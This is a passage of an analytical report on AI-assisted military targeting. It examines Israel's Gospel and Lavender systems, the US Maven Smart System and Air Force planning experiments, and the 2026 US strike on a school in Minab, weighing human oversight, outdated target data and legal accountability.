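The IDF now acknowledges Gospel and Lavender by name. A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, quotes an intelligence official as saying that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the IDF's "big data processing" systems. This supports the IDF's claim that people approve the targets, but also suggests that at least some of the systems do more than store information. According to The Jerusalem Post, the same investigation found that senior IDF officers had debated whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny, so concern about the reviews extended beyond the soldiers who spoke to Abraham.

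Researchers have mostly had to rely on the same press reports and official statements. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) compares the two sides' accounts, finds them partly consistent and focuses on how people vetted the software's output. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona, more cautiously describes Gospel and Lavender as tools that help combine intelligence into target profiles.

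The film *NAZA* draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. It adds witnesses, but its confirmation of the 2024 account is not fully independent. Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations. Overton (2026), in *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza*, also separates the film's new material from what was already known.

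Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The IDF first said that nobody could verify whether they had served. Two weeks later, a military official told i24NEWS (2026) that all of them had worked in the first of seven stages of targeting and had no access to the rest. The Guardian, which produced the documentary, replies that some took part in several stages, including final approval. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the Guardian also says it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents and other confidential sources.

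Even if the official is right, the objection hardly weakens the claim about 20-second reviews. By the IDF's own account, intelligence officers identify the targets, so they should know how long that takes. The objection matters more for claims about how many civilian deaths were permitted, because a junior analyst may have seen a limit applied without knowing who set it or what exceptions it had.

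### Deference or permissive rules

The harm may have come from officers who trusted the software too much and approved strikes they would have refused after a proper look. Or it may have come from permissive rules, with commanders knowingly accepting doubtful targets and many civilian deaths, and officers doing what the rules allowed. Better training and displays might reduce deference to the software, but they would not change a rule that permits 20 civilian deaths.

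In Abraham's account, the 20-second review was largely a result of policy, though it resembles automation bias. Commanders had an estimate of the error rate but did not require officers to check the evidence. Under that policy, an officer might approve a name knowing that one in ten was wrong. Commanders may themselves have been deferring to the system if they trusted the sample too much. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and his colleagues, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from an AI system. That is some evidence against deference, though the experiment could not reproduce the pressure of a war in which leaders were demanding more targets.

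The deaths of relatives are harder to blame on reviewers' deference to Lavender. Suppose, using invented numbers, that aircraft attack 1,000 marked men at home, Lavender wrongly marked 100 of them, and each attack also kills three civilian relatives. The attacks would kill 3,100 civilians. A reviewer who removed every wrong name would save 100 men and 300 relatives, but 2,700 relatives would still die. Attacking all 1,000 men when they were alone would kill 100 civilians, even without review. When each attack on a home kills several relatives, the decision to attack there can matter more than Lavender's mistakes.

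Some testimony describes people who knew what they were approving. One officer in *NAZA* says he knew of hundreds of cases in which families were at home, talking or praying, when he gave clearance to bomb them. He explained that "the objective is to destroy". If this is true, he did not approve the strikes in the mistaken belief that each house held only a militant. Abraham and Szor add that in many cases the target was not at home, which could reflect tracking errors, a failure to check again before the strike, or both.

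*Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, another +972 and Local Call investigation, reposted by AURDIP, gives further evidence of permissive rules. It draws on conversations with 15 officers from military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. They said the army bombed residential blocks when it could not locate Hamas commanders in the tunnels below, and authorised attacks it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. A commander who orders such an attack already knows the intelligence is imprecise, so too much trust in a target list can't be the main explanation for the attack.

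The IDF and its defenders reply that the military estimates civilian deaths to limit them. Zlochin argues that *NAZA* misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties as deliberate mass killing, and the IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage". Estimating civilian deaths before a strike does not prove an intent to kill civilians, since US planners make such estimates too. But an estimate prevents a strike only if it affects the decision. If the limit is 20 civilian deaths, for example, a strike on a house can go ahead even when software correctly predicts that it will kill eight civilians.

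Software and permissive rules can also reinforce each other. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended to kill on a mass scale and that AI gave them the means. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violated international humanitarian law. A low threshold builds a tolerance for error into the system before any officer sees a name, so it is a permissive rule in the form of a software setting.

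### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be dated orders showing when commanders changed the threshold, the required checks and the permitted number of civilian deaths, if investigators could compare them with strike records. If deaths per strike rose as soon as the limit did, while the software and the kinds of target stayed the same, the rules would be the more likely cause. Abraham's sources said the army later stopped compiling lists of junior suspects to bomb at home, partly because of American pressure, so the records should allow a comparison of strikes before and after that change.

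Investigators could also compare targets that the software proposed with similar targets that analysts found themselves under the same rules. If civilian deaths were similar in both groups, that would suggest the rules were the cause. If officers approved wrong targets more often when the software had proposed them, even with evidence of the error in the file, that would suggest they were deferring to the software.

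Review logs could show how long officers spent on each name and which files they opened. The number of refusals alone would not distinguish deference from the effect of the rules, so the military could also put names it knew were wrong on a training list and order officers to check every entry thoroughly. Deference would be the better explanation if officers had enough time and evidence but still approved the wrong names. If they caught most of them, the short reviews in Gaza would seem more likely to result from the rules.

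The IDF holds most of the records such an inquiry would need. i24NEWS reported that, as of 7 December 2026, the IDF had not released figures on how often officers overrode the tools' recommendations or how many civilians and combatants died in the disputed strikes.

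## The Maven Smart System and AI planning tools in the US military

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the closest American counterpart to Gospel and Lavender. It combines intelligence, recommends targets and helps plan attacks. More than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026, about twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon has published far more about Maven's speed than about how officers check its recommendations.

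Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, which aimed to relieve analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the project's engineers built models that searched the video and alerted an analyst when something of interest appeared (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). The present system does much more, but because it doesn't release weapons, it is a decision-support system and probably falls outside Directive 3000.09. A House proposal described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* would partly fill that gap.

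### From sensor data to an approved strike

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, developed much of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study, describes the system as it stood then. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a later version, which US forces used in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Their accounts fit together as six steps:

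1. **Fusion.** Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and displays enemy and friendly positions on one map. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.
2. **Detection.** Computer vision programs search the images and highlight some of them for analysts to review. Users can choose which programs to run.
3. **Listing.** A commander asks for a kind of target, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior enemy commanders. Maven produces a list and ranks it by strategic importance.
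4. **Pairing.** Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and drafts a plan, including the munitions and the direction of attack.
5. **Approval.** An officer selects a target and a plan by clicking on the screen, and Maven sends the request through the chain of command.
6. **Assessment.** After the strike, Maven reviews the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

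A commander may enter only a coarse direction, such as to find air-defence radars, before the software shows a ranked list of sites. By then the software has selected the images that analysts looked at, matched certain sites to the description and ranked them. One more click brings up a plan with an aircraft, a bomb and a route. The commander can change any of these, but must find a reason to depart from a plan that already looks complete.

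### What language models added

In late 2024 engineers connected Maven to Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran campaign differ. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents and Maven uses the results.

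Both accounts could be accurate if "generate" mostly meant retrieving existing entries. Central Command keeps a list of targets in the region that the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers have scrutinized. Albergotti reports that AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. An analyst may therefore have finished the targeting for a fixed site years before the software determined that aircraft would attack it. A reviewer then needs to know whether the old entry is still true, and a summary of the documents behind it may not help if they are equally old.

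The model inside Maven can also change. After its dispute with Anthropic over safeguards, the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*. By May it had authorised eight AI companies to work on its most highly classified networks, up from one. Its AI strategy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry object that this leaves too little time to find out how a model fails. Frequent changes would also make it harder for officers to learn from experience when to doubt the output, a skill Hawley considered essential for Patriot crews.

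Kane and Chaudhry support their concern with the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. That range is weak evidence about Maven, because answering from memory is a different task from summarising a supplied document. A more relevant test would measure how often a summary omits the one line in a folder that casts doubt on the target.

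### Accuracy figures and their age

In tests reported in 2024, Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. The software was trained mostly on desert images and did worse in other terrain. Computer vision and Maven itself have changed a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the system that US forces used in Iran.

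No newer figures appear to be public. Stanley told the subcommittee that advanced AI can sift through large datasets faster than any analyst alone, and "often more accurately". He may well be right, since an analyst who has been watching video for fifteen hours is tired and easily outperformed. But he gave no error rate, so a commander can't use his claim to estimate how many of a hundred recommendations are likely to be wrong.

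Even a current percentage would need explaining, because "60 per cent accurate" could describe two different kinds of program. Suppose an area contains 100 missile launchers and many farm lorries. One program finds 60 of the launchers and flags no lorries. Another finds all 100 launchers but also flags 67 lorries, so about 60 per cent of its flags are right. A careful reviewer could remove the 67 lorries from the second program's list, but the first program would not show the reviewer the 40 launchers it missed.

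Accuracy also varies with conditions. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. This is good evidence that users can catch a machine's errors, but it came from a programme with a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback. The programme's exercises also used practice targets, which organisers can identify with certainty, whereas in a war nobody may ever find out what a destroyed building contained.

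### Speed and staffing

In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that was supported by more than 2,000 staff. Probasco notes that many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it covers efficiency, not how often either cell chose the wrong target. Army leaders hoped units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

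Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that Stanley said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped US forces attack 2,000 targets in four days of the Iran campaign, using more than 2,000 munitions. The total passed 13,000 in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry also cite *Project Maven*, a book on the programme, for the claim that Maven has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day.

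| Source | Targets | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and Chaudhry | About 1,000 generated and ranked | First 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Stanley's declaration | 2,000 struck | 96 hours | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| White House, Stanley | 13,000 struck | 38 days | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| *Project Maven* | 5,000 | One day | 17 seconds |

These intervals don't measure how long each target was reviewed, because many officers can work in parallel and staff may have examined some of the targets months before the war. The totals also don't show how much of the work Maven did, since the Air Force and Navy could bomb a great many prepared targets without it.

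Stanley's May statement gives two measures of the time saved. One passage says that Maven and a related data platform compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and another that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell "from weeks to hours". The two passages may describe different tasks, such as finding a target on a screen and coordinating the forces that will attack it. Neither indicates how long a person spent deciding whether the software had identified the target correctly.

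### Air Force experiments with AI battle plans

The Air Force has tested software for planning attacks on targets that someone has already chosen, in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH-2, held in 2025, human staff and AI tools received a set of targets and a set of aircraft and weapons, and drafted detailed strike plans. According to Major General Robert Claude, the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense (2025)).

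Some of the software's plans would not have worked. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, said the tools were about as accurate as people overall after two weeks of development. In one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted General Claude's measured assessment with the Air Force's enthusiastic press release.

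The next round, DASH-3, took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, and the Air Force published results in January 2026. The problems included investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. The software worked up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. At least one algorithm made fewer errors than the human planners (Breaking Defense, 2026). No results from a later round appear to be public.

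This rapid progress is a strong reason to let software draft such plans. Checking them is harder because there are so many. Two of the companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 97 per cent of those were valid, about nine of the 300 would be unworkable, and an officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to check them all.

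In practice, officers would look at a short list of plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained in the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* that the machines explore many plans and only some are executed. If the software showed an officer ten plans, each with an independent 97 per cent chance of being valid, the chance that at least one was unworkable would be 26 per cent. At 70 per cent validity, the officer would almost certainly see at least one bad plan.

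The U.S. Air Force says that it evaluated the plans after the tools had produced them, and that its researchers also collected data on the operators' performance and workload. The published percentages therefore describe the quality of the plans. They don't show whether an officer in a hurry would reject a bad plan. They also don't cover the risk of attacking the wrong building, because the DASH-2 planners took the targets as given.

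### The Pentagon's plans for agents

An *AI agent* is a program that works towards a goal in steps, choosing each one and using other software as it goes. The Pentagon wants agents to take on more military planning. Its AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Agent Network, which Indo-Pacific Command helps to lead. Stanley's office and European Command are developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative for decision-making and automating routine processes. By May, the department's general AI platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents for tasks ranging from searching federal law to giving real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict.

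The strategy set July 2026 as the deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. People who know Palantir's plans say it expects language models to do more of the planning in future and perhaps make targeting decisions autonomously. Albergotti adds that neither the company nor the military has indicated that it wants to remove people from the process altogether.

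As Klare describes Maven, an officer can review the list of targets before choosing one, and review the target before choosing a plan. An AI agent could search the images, select a site, match it with an aircraft and draft the request before anyone looked, so a person would approve the finished request rather than each choice. If the agent had five steps to complete, got each right 97 per cent of the time and made errors independently, about 14 requests in 100 would contain a mistake. An error in the first step, such as mistaking a garage for a workshop, would be especially hard to find because every later step would be consistent with it. A second agent checking whether the strike was lawful would also miss the error if it relied on the same description of the building.

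### Whether approval amounts to control

US military leaders have repeatedly said that people will continue to make the final decisions on strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the Iran campaign that AI tools sift through data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. He said the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

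Witnesses challenged this position in Congress on 16 September 2026. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped, because software is doing more to identify and recommend targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which examines human rights issues and does not write defence law, held the hearing for its inquiry *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None testified as a serving commander who could describe how reviews in the Iran campaign had worked.

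But their argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge. Douer and Meyer's model shows that a person can hold the final decision and still have little influence over it. Deptula's distinction is clear when software fires a weapon by itself, but much less clear when software selects the evidence, ranks the targets and drafts the plan, and an officer clicks to approve. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that approval "could end up just being a mere formality", according to Klare.

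Defenders of the software argue, with good reason, that the older process also deprived people of information. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his staff often left intelligence unused because they had too few analysts to process it. An officer who approved a strike in those years may have had more time per target, but could not consider reports that nobody had read. Software that finds such reports gives the officer more information on which to base a decision.

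Software may also catch mistakes that people miss. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images of a site pixel by pixel and reveal a new wall or entrance. Albergotti's sources thought such a check might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Unlike a program that proposes targets, this one would search for evidence against attacking. It would be an independent check only if it used images that the recommendation had not relied on. One bill in Congress would go further by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

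Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warns that people may come to rely too much on the software and cut short their own review. Whether that happens depends partly on whether commanders use the time the software saves to check targets. At the campaign's average of 342 targets a day, half an hour of review for each would take 171 hours, which 22 people could provide in eight-hour shifts. Having two reviewers spend an hour each on every target would require 86 people. Both numbers are small for a military with 100,000 Maven users, although a day with 5,000 targets would need more than 300 reviewers even at half an hour each.

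Commanders could instead use the saved time to strike more targets or cut staff, and the Army's way of measuring success encouraged this. Probasco found that General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led Central Command, judged the developers' progress by the efficiency of targeting. A reviewer who delays a strike for half an hour to get a fresh image lowers measured efficiency, even if the image shows that the target is a garage. If the Army also tracked how many wrong targets reviewers caught, the delay could count in the reviewer's favour.

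## The strike on the school in Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the Iran campaign, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once belonged to the base. The American target record still described the building as part of the base about ten years after it became a school. Maven reportedly recommended the site, which has led to a dispute over whether to blame people or AI.

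### The attack and the death toll

Four weeks after the strike, Just Security reported that it took place between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. and that three missiles hit the school compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran later placed the strike between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m. and found that two munitions had hit the school a short time apart. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), which quotes the mission's report, the first hit the lower floor and the second hit the floor above, where children had moved. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base.

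In both accounts, children survived the first explosion and died in a later one. The Navy's newer Tomahawks can change target in flight, so an officer might in principle have diverted the next missile if the officer had learned within minutes what the first had hit. At Kunduz, hospital staff could telephone American officials, yet the attack continued for nineteen minutes after their first warning. As far as is known, the school in Minab had no such contact. Just Security wanted investigators to find out whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles, but no public answer has appeared.

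Estimates of the dead vary by about 20:

- at least 165, according to Just Security in March;
- a reported 168, according to Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, in a March statement released by OHCHR (2026), his office;
- at least 175, according to the International Commission of Jurists (2026), also in March;
- 156, according to Minab's prosecutor;
- 157, including 123 children, according to the UN mission in September.

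*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports the prosecutor's figure and breaks it down into 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, so the breakdown omits someone or one of its numbers is wrong. The totals near 120 in many news stories count only children. The highest totals date from the first month. Early counts after a bombing often fall as families and officials identify the dead, but nobody has publicly explained the difference here. The UN mission's figure is probably the best available because it is the latest and comes from investigators outside both governments.

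### A record that nobody corrected

Sometime between 2013 and 2016, a new fence separated the building from the naval base. The watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. The school had a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink, and it had had an online presence for years.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US commands, kept labelling the building as part of the base. One analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database that US forces use to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. This account comes from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

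That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so an analyst could record a correct observation in one of them and reasonably assume the work was done.

The military had repeated warnings that old target data could be dangerous. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map. Some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in the target database. These warnings were about the system in general, and the only known warning about this building is the analyst's note.

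Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, the change the analyst observed should have led to a new vetting, but this could happen only if the note reached the people who applied the rule. If the standards' age limit for target information still applied, either Central Command had set a very long limit or staff renewed the entry without properly checking the building.

Old imagery only partly explains the strike on the school. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the building had been a school for at least three years. Unless the images were very poor, they should have shown the fence and the playground. Whoever used them may have measured the building's position without checking what it was used for.

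### The checks before approval

Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM) reportedly created the strike coordinates from the DIA's entry without checking it against current imagery or intelligence. Several later steps could have exposed the error, but most relied on the same entry.

CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether the command asked for formal vetting, which US doctrine makes optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Skipping it would have broken with what this official regards as normal practice, but not with a written requirement. If specialists did vet the building, they either missed the school or used the same outdated data.

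A military lawyer should also have reviewed the target. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have revealed the error, and calls the failure systemic. An estimate of civilian harm based on the same label would also have been too low, since few civilians would be expected inside a naval facility.

The no-strike list may have offered less protection than it appears to. If the DIA still maintained the list's data on schools, as it did under the 2015 instruction, then the same agency that listed the building as a military target was responsible for listing it as a school. No public account establishes whether the school was on the list. If it was, someone failed to compare two entries for the same place, much as the headquarters at Bagram failed to compare the hospital's coordinates in Kunduz.

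The Pentagon had also been cutting the staff who worked to prevent such deaths. In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, it adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm and began hiring specialists to carry it out. In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it moved to close the programme's offices. Shortly before the war, these cuts may have removed people who would have asked about civilians near the base. They can't explain why the entry was wrong, since it stayed wrong throughout the years when the programme was growing. A Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder also warned that the Pentagon was underfunding human review of lethal decisions.

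Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. A shortage of experienced staff makes the failure easier to understand, but it was also a reason to attack fewer targets on the first day.

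The public does not know who approved the strike, what that person saw or how long they took. The approval raises no formal difficulty under Directive 3000.09, because a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by people is not an autonomous weapon, and Maven probably falls outside the directive.

### What officials and investigators have reported

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, without evidence, and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks. The United States is the only country in the war known to use them.

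A preliminary US military inquiry, reported by several news outlets in March, found that American forces were probably responsible and that the cause was a targeting error based on the DIA's outdated label. The inquiry was still examining whether the error came from human analysts, AI-assisted mapping software or both, although officials thought AI was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's article, whose headline says that humans and not AI were to blame, relied on sources who took the same view.

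Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, went a little further in public on 19 May when, according to Shalev, he conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that the military still had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

The UN mission published its findings on 17 September in report A/HRC/63/61. It attributed the strike to the United States and blamed a reckless failure to verify the target. According to Shalev, its investigators had written to Washington three times and received no reply. The report is hard to dismiss as Iranian propaganda because the mission also found that Iran's authorities had committed crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

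By October the role of AI was in dispute again. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Later press accounts, citing people involved in the unpublished inquiry, added that staff had trusted the system too much. On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general and former CENTCOM commander, said he believed a human had made the final decision. His belief is compatible with the press accounts, because a person who trusts software too much can still make the final decision.

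| Date in 2026 | Account | Explanation of the strike |
|---|---|---|
| March | Preliminary US inquiry, as described by Just Security | Outdated DIA label; officials think AI an unlikely cause |
| 19 May | Admiral Cooper, as reported by Shalev | An American missile; no cause given |
| 17 September | UN fact-finding mission | Reckless failure to verify what the building was |
| October | Bloomberg, as reported by EconoTimes | Maven recommended the site |

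The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own findings by early December 2026. It opened a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

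Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Bloomberg later reported, on 15 October, that top officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report does not seem to have been released since, so the claims about Maven still rest on anonymous sources. By contrast, the military released a detailed summary of its Kunduz investigation within seven months.

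### The war crime the UN mission named

The mission found that the attackers aimed at the school building, which it called "the intended point of impact", and were reckless about what the building was. This finding rules out a stray missile or a blast that spread from the base. Some news reports went further than the mission did, saying it had found that the United States intentionally attacked a school.

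The mission named the crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" that kills or injures civilians or damages civilian property, as quoted by Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. It reasoned that the United States had chosen the building as a target but had not verified it thoroughly enough to find out that it was a working school. The mission concluded that this failure went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted "wilfully", by which it meant recklessly. It used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

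Gabor Rona thinks the UN fact-finding mission could have said more to make a convincing case (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Lawfare, 2026). A fuller argument would help, for example, on the choice of crime. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon or method that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited. The usual example is firing rockets into a town without aiming at anything, whereas in Minab precise missiles hit the building their users had chosen.

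The mission's choice is still defensible. A strike aimed at a school is not directed at a military objective, however accurate the missile. If an attacker fires without finding out what a building is, they also treat civilian and military buildings alike. But this reading could turn almost every case of mistaken identity into an indiscriminate attack, unless recklessness separates the criminal cases from the rest.

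The other obvious charge, intentionally attacking a civilian object, is weak for a different reason. Just Security argued in March that under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would have to prove intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence would not suffice. Nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. But older war crimes law can treat recklessness as wilful conduct, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in 2003 when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. The UN mission and Just Security's analysis therefore disagree more about which mental element to apply than about the facts.

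Recklessness means ignoring a known risk. An officer who knew the entry was ten years old and approved the strike anyway might have been reckless. An officer whose screen showed "naval facility" with no date would have a much better defence, though a careful officer would have asked how old the entry was. The mission attributed recklessness to the United States as a whole, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was reckless. That would require evidence of what each officer saw, which the Pentagon holds.

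Prosecutors could bring a lesser charge at a court martial under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which punishes dereliction of duty, including through negligence. Just Security considers this the more realistic route, provided investigators can show that a specific service member failed to update or check the data. Many people handled the entry over the years, and each could point to someone else who should have caught the mistake.

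### Human error and AI error

"AI error" could mean that software misclassified an image of the school as a naval building. The evidence is against this, because the wrong label came from the DIA's records. The officials who in March thought an AI error unlikely may have meant only this kind of error.

It could also mean that software used the old label, put the building on a list of recommended targets and gave reviewers no reason to doubt it. Bloomberg's report is compatible with this. The March and October accounts may therefore both be right, because a human mistake could have created the false entry and software could then have passed it on as a recommendation.

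The bad record was a more basic cause of the strike than Maven. Without Maven, an officer listing Iranian naval sites by hand would have found the same mislabeled entry and might well have chosen it. If someone had corrected the entry, Maven would have been unlikely to recommend the school.

But this comparison assumes that planners would have reached the entry in either case. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If CENTCOM had 4,000 validated sites in Iran and was equally likely to pick any of them, a given site would have a 10 per cent chance of being chosen on a day with 400 strikes and a 25 per cent chance on a day with 1,000. Planners don't choose at random, and a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz may have been near the top of any list. Still, software that helps a military use more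 of its old records in a day can lead it to act on more of the errors in those records.

Software can also make a mistake harder to notice. Just Security warns that Maven or a similar tool may have "laundered" the old label, giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. A fact that a reviewer could recognize as old on an index card may look new on a ranked list, with a missile and a route already attached. A reviewer who treats a recommendation based on the label as separate evidence counts the label twice.

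Nobody has published what the reviewers in this case saw. If Maven displayed the age of the entry and they ignored it, more of the blame belongs to them and to whoever set their pace. If Maven hid the age, more belongs to the people who designed or accepted the display. Logs of the reviewers' screens and clicks should show which happened.

Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems largely did what their designers had programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The software could still be at fault, because a program can work as designed and recommend a target from a ten-year-old record if nobody required it to check the date. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. A system built for that purpose is unlikely to search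 for evidence against its own proposals.

Crootof's view that the main fault lay in how the Pentagon chooses targets fits these facts better than blaming either "humans" or "AI". "Human error" is too broad to be useful here, since it could mean the analyst who used an unconnected tool, the managers who left it unconnected, the staff who reviewed the building without correcting the entry, the officers who did not check it, or the commanders who wanted 1,000 strikes in a day. Each needs a different remedy. Retraining the officers, for example, would not stop another analyst's note from going into the wrong system.

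### The five questions

| Question | Minab |
|---|---|
| Evidence about the particular object? | A military label about ten years out of date, and imagery reportedly seven years old |
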